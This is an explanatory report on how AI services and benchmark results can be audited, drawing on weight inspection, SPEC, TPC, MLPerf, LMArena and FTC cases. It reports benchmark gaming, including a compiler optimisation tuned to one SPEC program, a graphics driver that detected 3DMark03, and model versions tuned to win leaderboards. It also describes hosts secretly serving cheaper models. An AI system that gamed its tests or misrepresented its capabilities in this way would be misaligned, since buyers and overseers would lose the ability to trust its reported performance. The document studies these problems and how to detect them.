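Inspectors who check package weights routinely deal with small, honest variations. In the United States, they follow *Handbook 133* (2026) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It requires that packages in a lot contain at least the labelled amount on average, and that no package fall short by an unreasonable amount, even if others are overfilled.

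The inspector takes a random sample of 12 packages from a lot of 12 to 250, 24 from a lot of up to 3,200, or 48 from a larger one. After subtracting the weight of the packaging, the inspector calculates how far each package is from its label. If the sample averages less than the label, the lot still passes the first rule as long as

$\text{average shortfall} < c \times s$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the packages in the sample and $c$ is 0.635 for 12 packages, 0.422 for 24 and 0.290 for 48. This allows for the chance that the inspector drew unusually light packages from an honest lot. NIST says a lot that meets the average requirement has a 95 percent chance of passing.

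Suppose an inspector weighs 12 bags of sugar labelled 500 grams, and their weights have a standard deviation of 8 grams. The sample can average up to 5.1 grams short and still pass. With 48 bags, the limit would be 2.3 grams, because the average of a larger sample varies less by chance.

Under the second rule, NIST allows a single 500-gram package to fall short by at most 21.7 grams. No package in a sample of 12 or 24 may exceed that limit, and only one in a sample of 48 may. A seller whose packages meet the labeled weight on average can still fail this rule. The baker in the opening section made 500-gram loaves that typically varied by 20 grams either way, so a sample of 12 would fail about 83 percent of the time. To have a 95 percent chance of passing, the baker would have to raise the average to about 531 grams or reduce the typical variation to about 8 grams.

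British law sets two limits on underweight packages. For a 500-gram package, the tolerance is 15 grams, according to the government's guide *Weights and measures*. Only a small proportion of packages may fall short by more than 15 grams, and none by more than 30 grams. NSAI, the Irish regulator, puts the permitted proportion at one in 40.

Some correctly filled packages get lighter after they leave the factory. Flour dries out, so NIST allows an extra 3 percent for lost moisture. For several products, including pasta and fresh poultry, a shortfall within the allowance puts the lot in a "gray area", and the inspector asks the packer for its records before deciding. Inspectors may screen products quickly with smaller samples, but they must run the full test before taking enforcement action.

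Testing products in a shop covers imports and damage during transport, but makes it harder to tell whether the packer, distributor or shop caused a shortage. Similarly, an auditor who gets poor answers through an AI gateway can't easily tell whether the gateway or the host is at fault, but can test the host by buying from it directly.

### A tolerance for an AI service

These two rules could also apply to an AI service. For speed, each request could count as a package. For accuracy, the package has to be a batch of questions, because a single answer is either right or wrong.

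Suppose a host claims that its model answers 90 percent of a certain kind of question correctly, under stated settings. The contract could require an auditor to send 48 batches of 100 fresh questions, each in a randomly chosen hour, and fail the service if either of these happens:

- **Average:** the mean score is below 90 percent by more than 0.290 times the standard deviation of the batch scores.
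- **Single batch:** more than one batch scores below 80 percent.

The table shows how often a service would fail each rule if the cheaper model it sometimes substitutes answers 70 percent of the questions correctly. The figures assume the questions are a random sample from a large pool.

| What the host does | Fails the average rule | Fails the single-batch rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always serves the advertised model | about 3% | under 0.1% |
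| Uses the cheaper model on a random 10% of requests | 99% | 5% |
| Uses the cheaper model for every request in 10% of hours | about 50% | 96% |

The true average is 88 percent in the last two rows. Concentrating the cheaper answers in certain hours makes the batch scores vary more, which raises the shortfall that the average rule permits. But it also produces some very poor batches, which fail the second rule. The 4,800 requests would cost about $154 at 3.2 cents each, the price in the opening section's Claude Opus 5.5 example.

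The 90 percent figure is the weak point. Horse DNA does not vary between laboratories or from month to month, so the FSAI had a stable reference. A laboratory can also keep part of a burger and retest it, whereas an auditor can save an AI model's answers but cannot send new questions to last month's service. Even the advertised model's score depends on the wording of the prompt, the settings and the choice of questions. If that model's true score on the auditor's questions is 89 percent, an honest host would fail the average rule more than half the time.

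The auditor could ask a trusted copy of the model the same questions and use its score as the target, with a larger tolerance because that score would vary too. The contract could also include an allowance like the one for moisture. With an extra one-point allowance, an honest host that scored 89 percent would again fail only about 3 percent of the time. But if the true score were 90 percent, the average rule's chance of catching a host that substituted another model on a random 10 percent of requests would fall from 99 percent to about 55 percent.

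## How software benchmark bodies police published results

A computer's speed, like an AI model's accuracy, depends on the test and the settings, and in the 1980s each computer maker could choose both. Buyers often relied on small programs that one person had written. The best known was Dhrystone, whose author, Reinhold Weicker, later wrote that such programs were not enough to characterise larger and more sophisticated machines. The programs were also short enough for a maker to tune its compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip, to them.

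A company that published realistic figures could lose sales to one that exaggerated, so it had reason to accept strict rules if its rivals did too. According to SPEC (2024), Hewlett-Packard, Sun, Apollo and MIPS, prompted by a trade newspaper, set up the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) as a non-profit in November 1988. Database sellers formed the Transaction Processing Performance Council (TPC) the same year. MLPerf, which measures how fast computers train and run AI models, began in 2018, and the MLCommons consortium now manages it. All three bodies measure their own members' products.

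### SPEC's rules

SPEC's latest processor benchmark, CPU 2026, has 52 programs in four suites. SPEC's rules take a tester through these steps:

1. Compile the programs from source code that SPEC supplies and that the tester may alter only in rare cases. For the "base" score, all programs in a suite that use the same language get the same compiler settings. An optional "peak" score allows separate tuning for each program.
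2. Run each program three times and take the middle time, or twice and take the slower one.
3. Divide a reference machine's time by the measured time. If several copies run at once, multiply by the number of copies. The overall score is the geometric mean of these ratios:

$\text{score} = (r_1 \times r_2 \times \cdots \times r_n)^{1/n}$

4. Publish the hardware, software versions, settings and anything else a stranger would need to get the same score.

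SPEC requires the tested product to be one that customers can buy. A company may publish a score for an unreleased machine if every component will be generally available within three months. If the company learns that the finished machine will be more than 1.75 percent slower overall, it must publish a new result. But if a machine already on sale slows down, perhaps because of a firmware update, SPEC only encourages a new result. The same exemption would leave a serious gap in rules for AI services, which can change every week.

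SPEC employs no independent auditor and states that it assumes the tester is honest. It relies on the tester's rivals to read the disclosures. A committee typically reviews submissions over two weeks, and each submission gets a primary reviewer who should not sell any technology that affected the score. Companies can also publish a CPU score without this review, but any SPEC member can then demand the raw files. The company must supply them within ten working days, and they become public.

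If the committee finds that a published result broke the rules, SPEC replaces every score on the page with "NC" (non-compliant) and adds the reason. SPEC does not guarantee accuracy even for results that pass, and its disclaimer leaves responsibility with the submitter.

### The Intel compiler

In February 2024, SPEC added a note to many results for its previous processor benchmark, CPU 2017. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) reported the first count, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* later put the number above 2,600. Most of the results were for servers with Intel's Sapphire Rapids chips. The testers had used versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 of Intel's compiler.

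According to SPEC's note, Intel's compiler used prior knowledge of one program's code and data to make a change that would help few other programs. The program, xalancbmk, converts documents from one format to another. SPEC has not published the details of the change. The note cites rule 1.4 of SPEC's CPU 2017 rules, which requires an optimization to benefit a wider class of programs than the benchmark itself.

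Tom's Hardware, citing the website Phoronix, reported that the change could raise the overall integer score by 9 percent. Club386's *Intel is accused of cheating its CPU performance but not by AMD* applied that figure to the version of the test that times a single task, and gave about 4 percent for another measure. The integer score combines ten programs, so making one of them $f$ times as fast multiplies the score by $f^{1/10}$. xalancbmk alone would have to run about 2.4 times as fast to raise the score by 9 percent, or about 1.5 times as fast to raise it by 4 percent.

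SPEC (2023) still displays one affected result, for a server from xFusion. The server's ratio for xalancbmk is 707, and its ten ratios give an overall score of about 464. If the special treatment raised the overall score by 4 percent, the score would otherwise have been about 446 and the xalancbmk ratio about 478.

ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared a flagged Hewlett Packard Enterprise server with a Dell server that had a newer, faster Intel chip and a compiler without the optimization. The Dell was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk. The servers differed in other ways too, but their processor cores were almost identical, so the compiler is the most likely explanation for the xalancbmk result.

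SPEC left the scores on display "for historical reference" rather than replacing them with "NC", and said it would publish no more results that used the optimization. News reports that called the results "invalidated" therefore overstated what SPEC did. The ruling did Intel little harm beyond embarrassment, because the compiler version that testers were by then using for Intel's next chips no longer contained the optimization.

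SPEC's disclosure rules alone could not have exposed the problem. The xFusion page lists the compiler's version and every setting, and a customer who bought the same server and compiler would probably have got the same score, but that score was a poor guide to how fast the customer's own programs would run. Similarly, an AI model trained heavily on questions resembling a public exam would achieve its advertised score but do worse on the buyer's work.

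The CPU 2026 rules now define a "benchmark special" as an optimization tuned so narrowly to a SPEC program that it would not reasonably apply to independent software. Evidence against an optimization includes signs that it recognizes a SPEC program by name or contains pieces of the program's code. A company can defend its optimization by showing that it speeds up at least one independently written, real program by more than 1.75 percent, based on the medians of ten runs with the optimization on and ten with it off. If both sides prove their case, or neither does, the committee weighs less decisive evidence, such as whether the conditions that trigger the optimization would occur in ordinary software.

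This is clearer than the old rule but fairly generous. An optimization that more than doubled the speed of a SPEC program could pass if it also made one other program 2 percent faster, unless somebody proved that it depended on SPEC's code, though the committee reserves the right to review such cases.

### Nvidia's drivers and 3DMark03

Intel's compiler changed the program before the test began, but a graphics driver, the software that controls a graphics chip, can change its behaviour during the test. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia was accused in 2003 of doing this to raise its scores in 3DMark03, a test that measures how quickly a chip draws scenes from imaginary games.

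The camera in Futuremark's graphics benchmark 3DMark03 followed the same path in every run. Nvidia's driver detected the test and left out parts of the scene that the camera would never show. Testers with a special version of the program moved the camera off its path and found pieces of the scene missing. In May 2003, Futuremark released a patch that prevented the driver from recognising the test. The score of Nvidia's top chip fell by about 24 percent. A rival chip from ATI lost about 2 percent, and ATI promised to remove its own optimisations.

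Nvidia's driver left out whatever lay behind the fixed camera in Futuremark's benchmark, and Futuremark first called this cheating. Less than two weeks later, the two companies issued a joint statement calling it an "application specific optimization" and not a cheat. Drivers do contain legitimate adjustments for particular games, but this one would be useless in a game, where the player can turn around. The measurements had not changed between the two statements. Futuremark depended partly on membership fees from hardware companies, and Nvidia had left its programme a few months before the dispute, so readers had reason to wonder whether commercial pressure explained the reversal.

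### TPC's auditors and prices

TPC, which tests complete database systems, also had trouble with an optimization that seemed to exist for the benchmark. In 1993 a consulting firm accused Oracle of adding a feature called discrete transactions to its database to raise its scores on a TPC test. Oracle replied, correctly, that no TPC rule forbade it. TPC then banned features made only for benchmarks, and Oracle withdrew its results on that test.

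Tech Monitor reported that the new rules allowed tests only of products that customers in the relevant market used or could buy. TPC also made independent audits mandatory, and it would license the auditors while the manufacturers paid them. As in financial auditing, this gives auditors a reason to please the companies they audit, but TPC can withdraw their licences, and competitors can examine the same evidence.

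An older document, TPC's *Disclosure Requirements*, describes the checks on results from a database test called TPC-D. A certified auditor reviewed the result, and the company had to file a full report with TPC before announcing it. For the next 60 days, any member could challenge it. A technical board considered the challenge, and the members confirmed the decision. TPC's current policies separate "Enterprise" benchmarks, which companies implement themselves from a written specification, from simpler "Express" ones, which come as ready-made software. Enterprise results need a certified auditor, but other members can review an Express result instead.

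TPC also requires companies to report the price of the system they test, including hardware, software and typically three years of maintenance. If a database system costs $900,000 and handles 6,000 transactions per second, its price-performance figure is $150 per transaction per second. Rivals can check the price list behind that figure. This discourages companies from winning with impractically expensive machines. TPC's pricing specification has covered rented cloud computers since 2015, which makes it a plausible model for AI services. Under a similar rule, a host that advertised its speed would also have to state what customers would pay to get it.

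TPC's safeguards did not protect its TPC-D benchmark from a legitimate new feature. In the late 1990s, databases began storing summaries in advance, and because the test's questions were known beforehand, some systems could answer them almost instantly. Stored summaries also help customers who ask the same questions every day, so TPC could not reasonably call the feature fraudulent. In 1999 it retired TPC-D and replaced it with two tests, one of which restricted the practice. A provider that stored the answers to a public AI benchmark would also be able to answer almost instantly, but customers would benefit much less.

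Under TPC's fair use guide, companies may use the TPC name only with official results for products that customers can buy now or within six months. Publicity that quotes a result must generally include the performance, the price-performance figure and the availability date together.

SPEC (2026) similarly requires a claim to state its source and the date on which the company looked up competing results, and it prohibits comparing scores from different benchmarks. The company must also say which group of machines it is comparing, but the rules allow even an absurd group. SPEC's own example is a company that claims the best score among computers with Art Deco paint.

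### MLPerf's tests and audits

MLPerf comes closest to checking AI services because it measures AI models running on real hardware. In its "closed" division, all companies run the same model on the same task. An MLPerf program sends the questions and records the response times. Companies may quantize the model but not retrain it, and its accuracy must be at least a set fraction of the reference model's, often 99 percent.

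MLPerf's accuracy test avoids the argument over whether quantization is dishonest. A buyer who accepts the test gets a clear minimum, and the company may save money in any way that keeps accuracy above it. But the minimum applies only to the tested task, so a 4-bit model that passes on news summaries could still do worse at long mathematical problems.

MLPerf measures speed and accuracy in separate runs, so a company could use a fast but less accurate version of its system for the speed run and the proper version for the accuracy run. MLPerf has compliance tests to catch such tricks. One records a random sample of answers during the speed run and compares them with those from the accuracy run. Another sends the same question repeatedly and checks whether the system becomes suspiciously fast, which would suggest that it is storing answers. The rules also forbid software that recognises the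 benchmark and behaves differently.

After the submission deadline, the companies that entered can inspect each other's code, settings and logs and raise objections before MLCommons publishes the results. The rules for inference benchmarks, which test trained models, also allow up to two audits per round, one of a randomly chosen submission and one of a submission the review committee selects. The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the company, and the company must supply enough material to show that it complied, including access to the machine if necessary.

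A random audit of one submission per round is a weak deterrent by itself. If 25 systems were eligible, each would have a 4 percent chance of selection. With two rounds a year, a company entering one system each time would wait more than 12 years on average to be audited. The review by rivals and the compliance tests therefore matter more, but they only cover companies that enter, and a company that expects a poor result may stay out.

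### Llama 4 on LMArena

AI leaderboards became influential without most of these rules. On LMArena, visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings. If models A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected chance that a voter prefers A is

$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$

A lead of 100 points means winning about 64 percent of the time.

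In April 2025, Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, which put it in second place. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which Meta said in a note it had optimized for conversation. The version available for download was different, and it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

LMArena said Meta should have been clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons to show what voters had preferred, and changed its policies to emphasise fair and reproducible evaluation. Meta had disclosed that the ranked model was a different version, but this did little for a buyer who saw only the model's name and its place in the ranking. SPEC would have required a name that customers could use to order the product.

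Later that month, researchers at Cohere, Princeton, Stanford and other institutions published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a broader criticism of LMArena. They found that Meta had tested 27 private model versions on the site before the launch of Llama 4. A company could test many versions this way and publish only the score it liked. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's comparisons, which could help them train models to win there. The researchers wanted LMArena to limit private versions, forbid companies to withdraw scores and choose models for comparison more evenly.

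Private testing can raise a rating by luck alone. Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions, and chance typically moves each rating by 5 points either way. The highest-rated version will land about 10 points above its true rating on average. A 10-point lead corresponds to an expected win share of only a little over 51 percent, but it can move a model several places in a crowded ranking. Votes after the launch would gradually remove this bonus, but not an advantage gained by learning what the site's voters like.

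LMArena replied that the paper contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024, that all developers could test privately, and that scores for unreleased models would be of no use to people who couldn't try them. But it accepted the criticism of how it chose models for comparison and said it would change the method. It has since changed its default ranking to adjust for the length and formatting of answers, which reduces the reward for a chatty style.

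Private testing is useful because it shows developers which version people prefer. SPEC's testers can also run a benchmark privately as often as they like and publish their best result. This matters less for SPEC because a computer takes almost the same time on every run, and other people can repeat the test. LMArena's votes are noisier, so readers need to know how many versions a company tried, or see a rating based only on votes cast after the company chose which version to release. Some of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, which sells competing models, but LMArena did not dispute that private testing took place.

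### What an AI seller should publish

A host could describe its service much as SPEC's testers describe a computer. For gpt-oss-120b, the description might include the date of the weights, their precision, the serving software and its version, the chat template, the temperature and the amount of reasoning allowed. The host could then make a speed claim that another company could test, such as "median of 510 tokens per second after the first token, over 1,000 requests with 3,000-token prompts, from 2 to 8 November 2026, on the standard endpoint at the listed price".

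For accuracy results, the host would also have to publish the scoring code and the questions, or have an independent tester keep some questions private so that nobody could train on them. Moonshot's verifiers already provide some of this material for the Kimi models. Developers of closed models can't publish weights, but they can name a fixed version, disclose the settings and keep that version available long enough for others to repeat the test. These measures don't help if the seller's contract forbids customers from publishing their results.

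The tested service must also be the one on sale, bought at its normal price through an ordinary account. A special endpoint for benchmark organisations would fail that rule even if it ran the same weights, because it might have less traffic or a higher limit on reasoning. An AI seller should also mark its score as out of date whenever it changes the model, precision or default settings, whereas SPEC lets an old score stand after a product slows down. Buyers could not tell from the score's date alone that the model had since been replaced.

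### Rivals as judges

Competitors are well placed to judge each other's results because they understand the technology well enough to recognise an implausible score and lose sales if a false one stands. SPEC forbids its members to copy a new optimization from a submission until its review has ended, which shows how closely they read each other's results.

SPEC's voting rules give some protection to both sides. Many decisions need more than two-thirds of the votes. In a committee of 15 that uses this rule, 11 members must agree that a submission is non-compliant, so five can block the finding. If the finding passes and the company appeals to the steering committee, the company needs more than two-thirds of the votes there to have its result accepted.

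Judges of this kind are weakest when most of them benefit from the same practice. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Dell and other server makers sold machines with Intel chips, so a compiler that raised the scores helped each of them. AMD, Intel's main rival, had the clearest reason to object, but nobody outside SPEC knows who objected or how long the discussion took. ServeTheHome suspected that somebody had found the optimization well before SPEC added its notes and that "everyone moved on". That is a guess, but the timing and the surviving scores are consistent with it.

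Buyers have little formal power in these bodies. Universities and other non-profits can join SPEC at a discount and may vote in its committees, but they cannot vote for its board unless they pay for full membership. A company that buys servers can join, but it would have to pay the fees and supply engineers to have much influence.

A similar body for AI hosts would probably be good at catching a member that served the wrong model, because every honest member would lose business to that host. It would be less likely to require hosts to disclose 8-bit quantization if most members used it. Customers and model developers would need enough votes to pass such a rule over the hosts' objections, and outsiders would need the raw results to check whether the body enforced it.

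## Legal consequences of a failed audit and the right to test

SPEC can mark a score non-compliant on its website, but someone who discovers that an AI host is serving the wrong model has to persuade others to act. A customer can bring a claim under the contract, a rival host can sue for false advertising under the US Lanham Act, and a consumer regulator can bring a case. An auditor who is neither a customer nor a rival can usually only publish the finding or report it, and the seller may accuse the auditor of breaking its terms in response.

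### When a claim is deceptive

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the main US law against deceptive business practices. Under a policy statement that it still applies (FTC, 1983), a statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a customer who is acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. If the seller targets a particular group, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand the claim. For most AI endpoints, that would be a software developer.

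Suppose a host lists a model at 16-bit precision but serves it at 4 bits. The listing is false, and the FTC presumes that express claims are material. Intent is not one of the three elements, so a host that misconfigured its servers by accident could also be liable. The case is harder if the listing gives only the model's name, because the FTC may want evidence of what buyers expect. A survey of developers, or proof that 16-bit endpoints sell for more, would then help more than another statistical test.

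The FTC generally ignores obvious exaggeration, and Anthropic's "top-tier results" probably qualifies. The FTC also hesitates to bring cases over cheap, frequently bought products that customers can easily evaluate, since their sellers depend on repeat business. AI answers are cheap and frequently bought, but customers can't easily tell a quantized model's answer from the original model's, so this reason for hesitating doesn't apply.

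Under the FTC's substantiation policy, a seller needs a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. The evidence required depends on factors such as the cost of testing, the harm a false claim could do and what experts in the field would expect. A seller that advertises "tests prove" must have those tests. The FTC can therefore win without showing that an accuracy figure is false, if the seller lacked adequate evidence when it published it. An audit that later confirms the figure doesn't cure the violation, though the FTC may then decide that the case isn't worth bringing.

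### Workado, Pieces and Presto

Workado sold a tool for detecting whether a person or an AI had written a text, and advertised it as 98.3 percent accurate. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis, training it on research abstracts. Workado took its figure from their results on academic text, but it sold the tool mainly for use on marketing copy and other plain language, and never tested it on such text. The students had also published results for non-academic text. Their best accuracy on a mixture of human and AI writing was 74.5 percent, and the model caught only 53.2 percent of the AI writing.

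Some accounts, including Crowell's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025), give 53 percent as the tool's overall accuracy. If both figures come from one test with equal amounts of human and AI text, the tool recognised about 96 percent of the human text as human. A student afraid of a false accusation would care most about that figure, while an editor trying to catch AI writing would care most about how much of the AI text the tool detected.

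Workado settled without paying anything and without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order*, issued in August 2025 and due to last 20 years, bars the company from making claims about how well its detectors work without competent and reliable evidence. Workado must keep its test data and its reasons for thinking the data suit the product's expected use. It also had to email its subscribers about the settlement. FTC staff may pose as customers to check compliance. Crowell notes that each later violation could cost the company up to $53,088.

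Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its tool to independent testing, but the FTC replied that the order already gave enough protection. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a summary of the supporting evidence online. The final order refers to that provision but doesn't include it, so customers still can't see the evidence behind future accuracy claims.

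In Texas, Pieces Technologies sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' conditions for doctors. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000. A hallucination is a confident but false statement. The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm* reports that at least four major hospitals supplied the tool with live patient data, and that the state found the company's accuracy claims "likely inaccurate".

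Reviewers would have to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors to be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below 1 in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours. The rate also means little unless the company specifies what it counted. If a summary contains 20 statements, one severe error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries.

The September 2024 settlement requires Pieces to explain how it defines and calculates any accuracy figure it advertises. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* describes the alternative of having an outside auditor substantiate the figure. Pieces paid no penalty, although Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) notes that Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation. The agreement lasts five years, but Texas can end it after one if the company asks. Pieces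 denies wrongdoing and maintains that its rate was accurate. It adds that the industry has no common way to classify such errors by severity, which is a fair point and a good reason for Pieces to publish its own classification.

False AI claims can harm investors as well as customers. Presto Automation sold restaurants a drive-through ordering system called Presto Voice. The SEC (2025) found that for a time every installed unit had run on another company's speech recognition, and that Presto had not disclosed this. Presto later installed its own technology and claimed that this eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the vast majority of orders still needed human help. The SEC ordered the company, which had by then left the Nasdaq stock exchange, to stop such violations. It imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation. The undisclosed use of another company's technology resembles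 model substitution, so a listed company that secretly resold another developer's model might have to answer to the SEC as well as to its customers.

None of the three paid a fine, so in the earlier deterrence calculation their loss from being caught would have been mostly legal costs and lost sales. Regulators do sometimes require payments, however. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 over claims about an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

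### Where the FTC has moved since

Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* reports that in December 2025 the FTC cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, which sold AI writing tools. The agency decided that the alleged facts did not violate the law and that the order burdened innovation. The case concerned a tool that could write fake customer reviews, not a false performance figure, so sellers can learn little from the reversal about accuracy claims.

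In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement on companies that secretly steer their models' answers. It mainly targets ideological steering, but Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the statement's reasoning also applies to other undisclosed objectives that conflict with what users expect. Ordinary hallucinations would not count as deception, but overstating how rarely a system makes mistakes still could, according to the law firm Spencer Fane (2026).

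The proposal would also require prominent disclosure. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) reports that a disclaimer buried in the terms of service would not be enough. Anthropic's hidden safeguard in Fable 5, which the company at first disclosed only in the system card, might have failed that standard. However, the proposal leaves unclear where ordinary safety training ends and deceptive steering begins. The proposal would not bind anyone by itself, because a policy statement only describes how the FTC intends to apply existing law.

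### European and British rules

The European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids companies from misleading consumers about a product's main characteristics or price. But a developer who buys for a company has to rely mainly on the contract and on a much shorter directive about misleading advertising to businesses.

A 2019 directive also gives consumers some protection when a continuing digital service changes. The provider may make changes beyond those needed to keep the service as agreed only if the contract allows them for a valid reason, the consumer pays nothing extra, and the provider gives clear notice. If a change does more than minor harm, the consumer can usually cancel without charge. Someone who pays monthly for a chatbot could use this rule, but the businesses that objected to DeepSeek's plan to retire V4 Pro probably could not.

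Italy's competition authority opened a consumer-protection case against DeepSeek in June 2025 because it thought the company did not warn users clearly enough about hallucinations. It closed the case after DeepSeek committed to better warnings. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies for misleading consumers without first going to court since April 2025. The fines can reach 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover. Separate rules cover misleading advertising to businesses, and they do not carry these fines.

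The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels in the instructions for use. That duty doesn't cover a general API sold to developers.

### What contracts promise

Business customers depend heavily on the terms the seller signed. 商傳媒's *AI模型名實不符引關注 恐衝擊服務合約及法律證據* (2026), a Taiwanese article on model substitution, notes that lawyers usually classify AI as a service rather than goods, so the warranties that come with physical products are hard to apply.

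Large cloud companies commonly promise that a service will be available 99.9 percent of the time, which allows about 43 minutes of failure in a 30-day month. If the service falls short, the customer gets a service credit, which is a discount on a later bill. Suppose a customer spends $10,000 a month, the service fails for three hours, and the contract provides a 10 percent credit. The customer gets a $1,000 credit even if the outage cost it $50,000 in sales, because the credit is usually the only remedy.

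Uptime suits a promise backed by service credits because both sides can count failed requests in their logs, the provider largely controls the result, and the credit limits what the provider owes for a bad month. Speed is sometimes suitable too. Microsoft, for example, has offered a latency guarantee to customers who reserve capacity for OpenAI's models.

Answer quality is hard to guarantee because it depends on prompts the provider has never seen, it varies at random, and the two sides may disagree about what a good answer is. But an uptime guarantee can leave the customer with no remedy when the service fails in other ways. A host running the copy of vLLM that garbled Kimi K2's tool calls could have had perfect uptime, because it answered every request.

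OpenAI has long supplied its services "as is" under its terms, and OpenRouter disclaims any warranty for the companies it routes requests to. Such disclaimers limit claims under the contract, but they don't excuse deception. According to the FTC's 1983 statement on deception, fine print may be insufficient to correct a misleading claim.

Providers also reserve the right to change or retire models. Anthropic has promised in its deprecation policy to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, while DeepSeek gave four days' notice for V4 Pro. Notice can give customers time to test the replacement, but it doesn't keep the old model running.

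A large buyer can negotiate better terms. The contract could name the model version and precision, require notice of any change, and include a test with a stated tolerance, such as the 48-batch test described earlier. It should also say who pays for a second test, let the buyer leave if the service fails again, and allow the buyer to show the results to an outside auditor. Small customers who click "I agree" can't get these terms and have to rely on a gateway or an independent auditor to bargain or test for them.

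### Terms that forbid testing

In the early 1980s David DeWitt, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and his colleagues compared several database systems. Oracle's did badly. Its chief executive, Larry Ellison, reportedly called DeWitt's department head and demanded that the university fire him. The university didn't, and Oracle began forbidding customers to publish benchmark results without its permission. Other software companies copied this restriction, now known as a DeWitt clause.

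US courts have rarely tested clauses that forbid customers from publishing reviews or test results. In 2002 New York's attorney general sued Network Associates, a security software company that had used such a clause to demand that a magazine retract an unfavourable review, and a court barred the clause in 2003. The judge objected mainly to wording that could make customers think some outside law forbade reviews, so the ruling leaves open whether a plainly worded clause would stand. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing honest reviews or performance assessments. A university laboratory or testing company can't be sure that the Act protects it, because the Act was written for individuals.

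Some sellers have moved to a middle position. The database company Databricks dropped its DeWitt clause in 2021. Amazon's cloud terms, which also apply to its Bedrock AI service, permit benchmarks but require anyone who publishes one to include "all information necessary to replicate" it. The tester must also let Amazon test the tester's own products and publish the results. The first condition is reasonable, and most good audits would already meet it. The second might make a rival host hesitate, but a university has few products for Amazon to test.

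AI companies restrict testing in other ways too. OpenAI's terms for individuals have barred people from extracting output "automatically or programmatically", so an auditor checking the ChatGPT app rather than the API may have to type every question by hand. A court could also read terms against reverse engineering as covering a test that identifies a model from its answers.

Providers have legitimate reasons for these terms. Automated requests use computing power, rivals can train models on the answers, and attackers can probe a safeguard until they find a weakness. Careless testers may also blame the provider for their own mistakes, as Gao and colleagues nearly did because of a wrong chat template. Limits on the number of requests and a ban on training rival models address the first two problems. A ban on publishing addresses neither, and it suppresses accurate results along with careless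 ones.

### Breaking the terms and breaking the law

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. For years researchers worried that the law covered anyone who broke a website's terms. Christian Sandvig, three other academics and a media company challenged it in 2016. Some of them planned to break job websites' terms by creating fake accounts to test whether the sites' algorithms discriminated by race or sex.

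In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a public website's terms would not by itself violate the parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act at issue. He therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the researchers had a constitutional right to test. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling. The following year the Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States*, the case of a police officer who had looked up a licence plate for money. It held that people exceed authorised access by entering parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not by misusing information they were allowed to see. The Court left open whether a written rule alone can put something off limits. Since 2022 the Justice Department has told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research, but that policy doesn't bind private companies, which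 can also sue under the Act.

On this reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an auditor who pays for an API account and sends ordinary prompts is fairly safe from prosecution. One who gets around a suspension by opening accounts under false names takes a greater risk. Either may still be liable for breach of contract. In 2022, an appeals court concluded that hiQ, a company that collected public LinkedIn profiles, probably hadn't violated the Act by doing so, but a judge found later that year that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement.

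### Safe harbours

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies adopt two protections for independent researchers. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting problems. Under a technical safe harbour, it would also promise not to suspend their accounts, or at least to give them an independent appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter supporting the proposal.

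The account protection probably matters more for the audits described here, because a company can close an account in minutes and rarely needs to sue. Changing copyright law wouldn't help much. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI research from the ban on bypassing digital locks, finding that the obstacles came mostly from the companies' control of their platforms.

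Longpre and colleagues were mainly concerned with safety research, in which a tester may have to ask for dangerous content. Checking a bill or a model's identity doesn't require that, so a company has less to fear from protecting people who do it. But researchers who register with the company in advance can no longer test it covertly. A university could solve this by holding a sealed list of auditors' accounts and revealing an entry only if the company suspends that account. The company would have to trust the university to keep people who are copying its models off the list.

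### Publishing a finding

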